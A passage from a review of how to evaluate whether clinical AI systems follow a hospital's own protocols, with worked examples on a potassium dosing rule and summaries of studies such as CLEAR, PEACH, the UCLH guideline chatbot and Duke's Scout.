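If somebody mistyped the dose in K-07 as 200 mmol, a model that always follows the text would recommend that dose, which could kill a patient. A model that falls back on its training whenever a dose looks odd would recommend 40 mmol, but it would also do so when the rule correctly prescribes 20 mmol, overriding the hospital's deliberate decision. Mo and colleagues do not say when safety should take priority over faithfulness to the text.

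A dose's distance from common practice helps to identify a typing error only when the dose is extreme. A model could reasonably question 200 mmol, but if the error had produced 30 mmol, neither a model nor a pharmacist could detect it from the number alone. Someone would have to compare the stored rule with the version the committee approved.

For these reasons, some of the protection has to come from outside the model. Code can block any dose above a fixed limit, whatever the rule prescribes. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises on traditional Chinese medicine and intercepts prescriptions that exceed its dose limits for 15 toxic herbs. In one software test, the system flagged a prescription for 50 g of ephedra.

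Tampering calls for similar precautions. Anyone who can edit the stored rules can change the advice for every patient those rules cover, and the citations will look the same as before. Such an edit can do more damage the more closely the model follows its rules, so a hospital whose model follows them very closely needs strict control over who can edit them. Software can also compare each stored rule with the approved copy before using it.

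For moderate differences, the model could follow the rule and add a note that the usual dose is 40 mmol. Clinicians would soon tire of that note if it appeared with every use of K-07, so the hospital would need a way to mark the low dose as intentional.

### CLEAR: comparing answers from different sources

Another approach is to have the system compare sources before it gives a final answer. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a system that answers each question three times, once from the model's memory, once from a local collection of documents and once from a web search. A verifier, itself another call to the model, then compares the answers and their evidence. It can accept one answer or request another search.

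Two further checks deal with conflicting answers. The override guard lets a web answer replace the others only if its evidence is credible, addresses the disagreement, supports the conclusion and explains why the competing answer is less appropriate. The challenge audit re-examines the answer shared by the model's memory and the local documents when the web search finds strong evidence against it.

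The table compares CLEAR's scores, out of 100, with those of the same model answering directly. NEJM-QA contains specialist exam questions, MedRBench contains published patient cases, and HealthBench Hard contains difficult health conversations.

| Test | o3-mini, direct | o3-mini, CLEAR | Qwen-3.5-9B, direct | Qwen-3.5-9B, CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM-QA | 84.1 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| MedRBench | 71.3 | 82.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
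| HealthBench Hard | 33.3 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 34.4 |

CLEAR helped in most of these comparisons but made o3-mini considerably worse on HealthBench Hard. The web search used GPT-4o even when the much smaller Qwen model was answering, so some of Qwen's improvement may come from GPT-4o. On three multiple-choice tests with Qwen, the extra search ran 123 times and led to an accepted revision 12 times.

The local documents in these tests were a public collection of medical texts, and a hospital's protocols would create a different kind of conflict. For K-07, the model's memory and the web would both give 40 mmol, and only the local rule would give 20 mmol. The verifier can declare a consensus when two of the three answers agree, unless the evidence contains a serious unresolved contradiction. The conflict over K-07 ought to count as such a contradiction, but the published design doesn't give local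 rules priority. A hospital would have to add that, for example with the ranking of rule sets that Al-Dajani and colleagues use.

The separate answers would be useful to a hospital even without the verifier. By storing the answer from memory next to the answer based on the rule, the system would in effect run a deletion test on every patient. A pharmacist could then see where the local rules change the model's advice.

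A hospital could also list known conflicts in advance. *ARCagent* has such a registry for disputes between guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome. It scored 6.3 points higher on questions about these disputes when it adapted its search to the question than when it simply searched first.

### When removing the knowledge changes nothing

If a model does better with a prompt full of medical rules, the rules may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine, in which the model picks the patient's syndrome and, in a second task, its cause from ten options. More than one option can be correct. The full prompt contains textbook standards and other expert knowledge. It also tells the model to check every option against every finding, rule out at least half of the options and give its answer in a fixed format. The official score measures overlap:

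*Score = options both chosen and correct / options chosen, correct or both*

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the model chose at least one correct option. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with and without the expert knowledge.

| Prompt | Score, syndrome | Score, cause | Hit rate, syndrome | Hit rate, cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.365 | 0.335 | 67.5% | 74.2% |
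| Expert knowledge removed | 0.364 | 0.353 | 79.4% | 79.0% |

Neither change in score was statistically significant, and the hit rate went up. Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to a guide based on insomnia patients, which the system loaded for every case. The knowledge influenced the answers without improving the score. In one case, a child with kidney inflammation received a diagnosis from the insomnia guide that wasn't among the options.

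The researchers present this as a strength because it suggests that experts can replace the knowledge without disturbing the rest of the system. They also acknowledge that adding the knowledge did not measurably improve the benchmark score. In a separate pilot on 539 insomnia cases, 41.0% of the model's reasoning traces cited the knowledge base's standards. The benchmark and the pilot used different cases, but together the results suggest that a model can cite its sources regularly without doing better because of them.

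The structure of the prompt, however, can have a large effect. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full framework raised the syndrome score from 0.289 to 0.556. Without the framework, the model often ran out of space before reaching a conclusion and gave a usable answer in only 38.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the whole gain to getting the model to finish. The two scores alone don't show whether the gain came from the framework's medical knowledge. Without that knowledge, and with only the list of options and the fixed answer format, the model scored 0.413. The researchers didn't test the full prompt with only the medical knowledge removed, so it is unclear how much that knowledge contributed to the rest of the gain.

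As in the TRACE ablation, removing the knowledge changed other things too, since it made the prompt thousands of characters shorter. Qwen3-4B may also have learned much of the textbook material in training.

### Why a paraphrase is the right baseline

A small edit to a question can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure does not by itself show gender bias.

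The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit to the rule does. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase much heavier than the edit would therefore hide a real effect, while a much lighter one could make the edit appear to have an effect when it has none.

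Comparing an edited prompt with reruns of the original is not enough either, because a paraphrase may change the output as much as the edit does. Yang and colleagues made 24 comparisons between the effect of an edit and the normal variation between runs. The edit had a larger effect in 14, but in 12 of those its effect could not be distinguished from that of a matched paraphrase. When they reanalysed an earlier study of gender and writing style in this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

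The method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than a paraphrase did. But many of the medical tests used only 100 cases, so they could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the clinical meaning, which would make the paraphrase baseline too high.

A dose is easier to test than a yes-or-no decision. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so random changes often go in the expected direction. A random change in a potassium dose will seldom produce exactly 10 mmol.

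### A test on the potassium rule

A hospital could test K-07 on past records, in a copy of the system that no clinician uses:

1. Select 200 patients who meet the trigger of K-07. Remove earlier potassium orders from their charts, or analyse those patients separately.
2. Make two copies of the rule. In one, change "20 mmol" to "10 mmol" wherever it appears. In the other, keep the dose and change a word or two, such as "give" to "administer".
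3. Run every patient with each copy, keeping the identifier, the other rules and all settings the same. Pass the rule to the model directly, so that routing errors don't affect the result. If the system has an auditor, it needs the same copy.
4. Count the recommendations of 10 mmol under each copy.

*Dependence = share recommending 10 mmol with the edited rule − share recommending 10 mmol with the paraphrased rule*

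The numbers in this table are invented.

| Result in 200 patients | Edited rule (10 mmol) | Paraphrased rule (20 mmol) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends 10 mmol | 150 | 6 |
| Recommends 20 mmol | 22 | 176 |
| Recommends 40 mmol | 24 | 14 |
| Recommends something else | 4 | 4 |
| Cites K-07 | 196 | 196 |

The dose follows the edited rule in 75% of patients. When the rule is only paraphrased, the dose moves to 10 mmol in 3%, so dependence is 72 percentage points. With 200 patients, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The citation rate is 98% under both copies. The dose didn't follow the edit in 50 patients, and at most four of them lack a citation, so at least 46 received a dose that K-07 no longer prescribed, with K-07 cited as the source.

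In the other rows, the 24 recommendations of 40 mmol probably come from the model's training. The 22 recommendations of 20 mmol are less likely to, because that dose is unusual outside this hospital. They may come from an old copy of the rule still in the system, or from a nursing note that mentions the earlier dose.

Evaluators can use the same patients to test whether the model follows a change to the rule's trigger. If they raise the eGFR limit in K-07 from 30 to 45, the rule no longer covers a patient with an eGFR of 38, and the model should stop recommending potassium based on K-07. A model that follows the new dose but ignores the new limit applies only part of the rule.

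Finally, the evaluators can change the dose to 200 mmol. Unlike with the earlier edit, the hospital wants the system to flag this dose instead of recommending it. The two results need separate scores, because averaging them would give the same score to a system that follows both edits and one that follows neither.

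## Studies in hospitals: clinicians, local documents and daily use

That test runs in a copy of the system that no clinician uses. On a ward, a doctor reads the recommendation and may follow it, change it or open the cited rule, so the patient's treatment depends on the doctor as well as the model. Studies that involve both clinicians and a hospital's own documents are mostly small and mainly measure how fast people get an answer and how they rate it.

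### Showing the hospital's own lines

At University College London Hospitals (UCLH), doctors look up local guidelines as PDFs on the intranet. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that finds the relevant passages and displays them without rewriting or interpreting them. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The model first picks a guideline from a fixed list. It then receives that guideline with numbered lines and returns the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary code displays those lines.

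The model returns line numbers instead of writing doses, so it can't misquote a dose. For example, if line 14 of a potassium guideline is "give potassium chloride 20 mmol by mouth once", the model returns "14" and the doctor sees the line exactly as the hospital wrote it. If the hospital changes the dose to 10 mmol, the doctor sees 10 mmol, whatever the model learned in training. But the model may leave out line 3, which excludes patients with an eGFR below 30, and the doctor has to judge whether the lines apply to the patient.

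Seven doctors, one to four years after qualifying, tried the chatbot on six guidelines, including one on low potassium. They looked up each answer in the PDF, then asked the chatbot and compared the two. For questions the researchers had set, the doctors rated 84.6% of 39 answers very relevant and the rest relevant. For questions they wrote themselves about a described patient, they rated 43.8% of answers very relevant and 50.0% relevant.

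The chatbot was also faster. Doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find the guideline PDF on the intranet and answer three questions from it. Typing the same questions into the chatbot and waiting for its answers took 34 seconds. That time doesn't seem to include reading the answers, which contained a lot of extra text. In an automatic test, an average of 43% of the returned lines were relevant, and for the guideline on hot swollen joints only 10% were.

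The same automatic test ran each question five times and measured 100% recall, meaning the chatbot returned every line in the reference answers. But the doctors ran each question only once and recorded two major omissions in 55 answers.

Doctors also wanted to know why the model had chosen particular lines. The researchers showed them reasoning from a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two doctors rated it very good in 72% of 18 answers. A different model seems to have chosen the lines, so that reasoning may fit the answer without showing how the chatbot reached it.

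### Line numbers and omissions

In June 2026 the group tested line selection with larger models and longer documents. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared it with two other methods. In one, the model copies out the relevant sentences. In the other, the model drafts an answer from memory, and a second call to the model then finds guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft. The main score was recall:

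*Word recall = words in the reference answer that also appear in the system's answer / all words in the reference answer*

The table gives word recall for three types of document. The UCLH and Somerset results come from one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the ranges for the national guidelines cover three other models.

| Documents | Copying | Line numbers | Draft first | Average answer, line numbers | Average reference answer |
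|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH acute care, about 750 words each | 83% | 94% | 87% | 109 words | 39 words |
| Somerset cancer care, about 3,150 words each | 53% | 57% | 64% | 147 words | 37 words |
| National (NICE) guidelines, about 5,200 words each | 83–89% | 85–94% | 90–92% | 223–441 words | 28 words |

Line selection worked best on the short UCLH protocols. The Somerset scores are low partly because clinicians wrote those reference answers in their own words, so exact guideline text can't match them closely.

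Longer answers make high recall easier to reach, and a system that displayed the whole guideline would score 100%. The prompts probably affect recall as much as the line numbers do. The line-number prompt includes an instruction to select as many relevant lines as possible, including uncertain ones, while the instruction in the copying prompt is to select the minimum. A fair comparison would use the same instruction for both methods. Word recall also gives every word the same weight, so an answer that omitted only the "20" from a 39-word reference would still score 97%.

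Clinicians' ratings are more informative about omissions. Three of the researchers compared the answers to 96 UCLH questions with the original guidelines. With line selection, 62.5% of answers contained the right amount of information, 29.1% contained too much, 8.3% had a minor omission, and none had a major one. A prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences produced shorter answers, but 16.7% of them had major omissions.

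Four of the line-number answers were irrelevant. An irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the doctor needed, but each answer received only one rating for completeness, so these four may have been rated as having too much text instead of as incomplete. One of the minor omissions concerned a kidney stone's size and position, which the guideline gives in a separate table.

The system must also choose a guideline before choosing lines to quote, and its prompt includes an instruction to pick the closest guideline if none fits. A doctor who asks about a condition with no local guideline could therefore get exact quotations from the wrong document.

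### An antibiotic guide in São Paulo

The Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo has its own antibiotic guide for adult inpatients. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, divided the guide into 249 pieces and used similarity search to select some of them for each question. GPT-4 then wrote an answer that named the protocol it was based on. Twenty physicians took part, and the evaluation used ten simulated cases.

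The system retrieved the right protocol in 83% of cases, and the physicians gave it a median usability score of 82 out of 100. Since the guide covers only six protocols, a miss rate of 17% is high.

A system could retrieve the right protocol and still recommend the wrong treatment from it. For pneumococcal meningitis, the guide has one entry for ceftriaxone alone and another for ceftriaxone with vancomycin, depending on how resistant the bacteria are.

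The prompt also contains conflicting instructions. It lets the model use papers and websites when the guide has no answer, but forbids it from recommending drugs that the guide doesn't cover. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether physicians followed the guide more often with the system than without it. The Beijing pneumonia study, which used past records, can't show that either.

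### PEACH in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital's chatbot PEACH helps staff prepare patients for surgery, for example by advising which drugs to stop. Its developers summarised 35 local protocols, totalling more than 400 pages, into 35,634 words and put the whole summary into the prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of using retrieval. This means no retrieval step can miss a protocol, but the summary can lose details because it has fewer than 90 words for each original page.

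*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an initial silent test, in which the chatbot's advice couldn't affect care. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual and only then asked PEACH. The researchers ran each of the 80 questions three times, and anaesthetists judged 232 of the 240 answers (96.7%) accurate.

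That figure does not measure protocol adherence. The researchers recorded whether the answer was in the hospital's guidelines for 54 of the questions, and for 27 of those it wasn't. In those cases, the anaesthetists judged PEACH against international guidelines, other evidence or expert consensus.

PEACH got one question wrong in all three runs. It advised stopping the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery, but the hospital's rule is three days. The protocol gave the three-day rule for "SGLT2 inhibitors (eg. dapagliflozin)", the class that includes empagliflozin, but didn't name empagliflozin. After the researchers added the name, PEACH answered correctly in all three runs.

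This correction was in effect a small rule-editing experiment. Changing the text changed the recommendation, which suggests that PEACH used the protocol for this question, although the researchers didn't test a paraphrased version as a control. It also shows that a model can fail to follow a rule that is clear to a clinician who knows the drug class. Accuracy rose to 97.9% with the three corrected answers, but the researchers had retested the same question that exposed the fault. A fairer test would use other drugs that the protocols mention only by class.

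The paper reports four potentially harmful answers out of 240 in its text, but its detailed list has eight, including the three empagliflozin answers. The abstract reports that PEACH sped up decisions in 95% of cases. That figure comes from two junior doctors' ratings of whether the answers would help them decide better or faster, and it counts neutral ratings as positive.

PEACH's citations are also less specific than those of a system with short rules. In the paper's example, the answer ends with the names of two protocol files, and a doctor must search them for the relevant passage to check it. The model was given only the summaries, so the doctor may find an exception in the full protocol that was left out of the summary.

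### The randomized trial of PEACH

*Clinical and economic impact of a large language model in perioperative medicine* (Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomized crossover trial of whether PEACH helped doctors in practice. The same doctors worked both with and without the tool. PEACH did not significantly reduce overall documentation time. It saved 5.8 minutes for patients of moderate complexity and 4.6 minutes for experienced doctors, but subgroup results are weaker evidence, particularly when the overall result is not significant. Evaluators preferred the notes written with PEACH in 57.1% of cases.

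The trial covered 272 consultations by 14 doctors, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In 26 consultations on PEACH days, the doctor didn't use the chatbot, and the researchers counted these in the comparison group. The review points out that this weakens randomization's protection against bias. If doctors skipped PEACH for easy patients, for example, the comparison group would gain some quick consultations and PEACH would look slower than it was.

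Singapore General Hospital's press release *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe* (2025) reported that PEACH saved nearly six minutes on medium-complexity cases, but not that it saved no significant time overall. It also announced that Singapore's health regulator had approved PEACH for use in healthcare settings based on the two studies. The projected annual saving of about S$197,500 comes from an economic model, and the hospital had not yet observed it.

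### Commercial assistants and hospital policies

Hospitals can now buy AI assistants that search the hospital's own documents. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT for Healthcare can connect to SharePoint, Teams and Outlook so that its answers reflect a hospital's approved policies and care pathways. AJMC (2026) described this connection in January. ERP Today's *OpenAI Is Targeting Hospitals and Patients Alike with Healthcare Platform* lists eight early adopters, including Boston Children's Hospital, HCA Healthcare and the University of California, San Francisco.

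Other deployments began without local protocols. HLTH's *Mount Sinai and OpenEvidence Integrate AI Clinical Decision Support into Epic EHR* (2026) reports that Mount Sinai in New York introduced OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant that bases its answers only on peer-reviewed literature and established guidelines. If K-07 were a Mount Sinai rule, such an assistant would probably recommend 40 mmol and cite a genuine source. On May 20, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles announced that it had also deployed OpenEvidence and planned to add its own pathways and protocols, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*.

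An AI assistant connected to a hospital's files has access to its protocols but may not find the right one. Shared folders and old emails often contain superseded protocols, so the hospital would need to restrict the search to approved documents.

### What users write into their prompts

Scout, a platform at Duke University's health system, searches one patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim. Its logs show what clinicians ask of it. Because Scout cites the patient's record instead of hospital protocols and doesn't recommend treatment, the logs can't be used to measure how well a model follows protocols.

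Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users of the search tool, Scout, over 11 months. Users wrote explicit decision rules, such as "if this, then that", into the prompts for 19.1% of tasks. In 15.6%, they limited what the answer could be based on, for example by telling Scout to use only facts in the chart. In 15.1%, they specified what to do about missing data.

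These decision rules may rarely resemble hospital protocols. In one example, the user tells Scout to leave out cancer and organ transplants if the patient has had neither. The percentages count tasks instead of people, and 45.5% of tasks used a saved or repeated prompt, so a few popular prompts could have a large effect on the percentages. A language model labelled the prompts, and the researchers didn't measure its accuracy.

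Still, about five in six tasks had no explicit grounding limit in the prompt, so a hospital can't rely on users to ask for one and has to build it into the system.

In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that drafted discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke's developers told the model to reproduce medication information word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart.

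In May, they found that part of the search could fail midway and leave Scout without evidence when it wrote its answer. The software had checked for evidence too early to detect this. It now checks just before Scout writes the answer.

Scout also has better evidence of saving time than PEACH. In a randomized crossover trial in seven specialties, it reduced time per task by 37.6%. Its answers met the trial's standard for being no less accurate than those produced without it, and they were more complete. A manual check of 187 claims found none that were invented. However, the two trials measured different things, because searching a record is only one part of a preoperative consultation.

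### Whether clinicians check the citations

FDA's exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but this doesn't mean that they do.

Selecting a citation in Scout opens a card with the original note or test result, so the doctor can check the source without searching for it. Yeh and colleagues report how often people used Scout, but not how often they opened these cards. That rate would be useful to log, although opening a card doesn't prove that the user read it carefully.

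In the UCLH study and the silent test of PEACH, clinicians reached their own answers first. This order protects patients and is good for judging accuracy, but it means the studies can't show whether a wrong answer from the chatbot would have misled anyone. In ordinary use the chatbot's answer often comes first, which makes automation bias more likely.

The readers in *eTracer* noticed only about a quarter of contradictions when they saw the supporting passages, and Duke's dosing error was obvious only to experienced reviewers. Both findings suggest that showing the source isn't enough for readers to catch errors, though neither shows how often doctors on a ward would miss a wrong citation.

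Counting complaints is also a poor way to find errors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a tool that helped decide which surgical patients needed joint care from another medical team. Doctors gave feedback on only 1,077 of 6,193 cases (17%). In those cases, the tool identified 94% of the patients who the doctors thought needed joint care, but its accuracy in the other 83% of cases is unknown. Seeing the tool's recommendation may also have led doctors to agree with it.

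A randomized experiment could measure the effect of citations directly. Doctors would review simulated patients, some with a wrong recommendation. At random, half of those recommendations would carry a citation and half would not:

*Effect of the citation on errors = share who follow the wrong advice with a citation − share who follow the same advice without one*

A positive result would mean that citations made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, and a negative result would mean that they helped doctors catch it. The experiment should also include correct recommendations, because citations would be of little use if they made doctors reject all advice more often. Logs of which citations doctors opened could show whether those who looked at the source caught more errors, though careful doctors might be more likely to do both even if reading the source didn't help.

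### The model's adherence and the clinician's

A hospital that wants patients to receive the care in its protocols has to measure what clinicians order as well as what the model recommends. In an invented example, 100 patients meet the trigger for K-07.

| | Doctor orders what K-07 prescribes | Doctor orders something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends what K-07 prescribes | 66 | 14 |
| Model recommends something else | 5 | 15 |

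The model's recommendation matched K-07 for 80 patients, but only 71 patients received what the rule prescribes. Doctors departed from the rule in 14 of the 80 cases where the model followed it, and they followed the rule in 5 of the 20 cases where the model did not. Some of the 14 departures may have been good decisions, such as withholding potassium from a patient who takes spironolactone.

Doctors might have followed the rule for 71% of patients even without the system, so the hospital would need a comparison group, such as similar wards without the system, to find out whether it helped. Randomizing whole wards would be better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who learns the 20 mmol dose from the system will probably use it for other patients too.

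None of the hospital studies described above showed that patients did better. The studies of the UCLH chatbot and the São Paulo system measured answers, retrieval or usability, and the PEACH trial measured documentation. Yeh and colleagues didn't assess clinical outcomes, and the review found that neither PEACH nor the joint-care tool had been shown to improve outcomes after surgery. Faster access to a protocol still helps a busy doctor. To measure outcomes for K-07, a hospital could compare how many patients in each group of wards have a normal potassium level at the four-hour recheck and how many have one that is too high.
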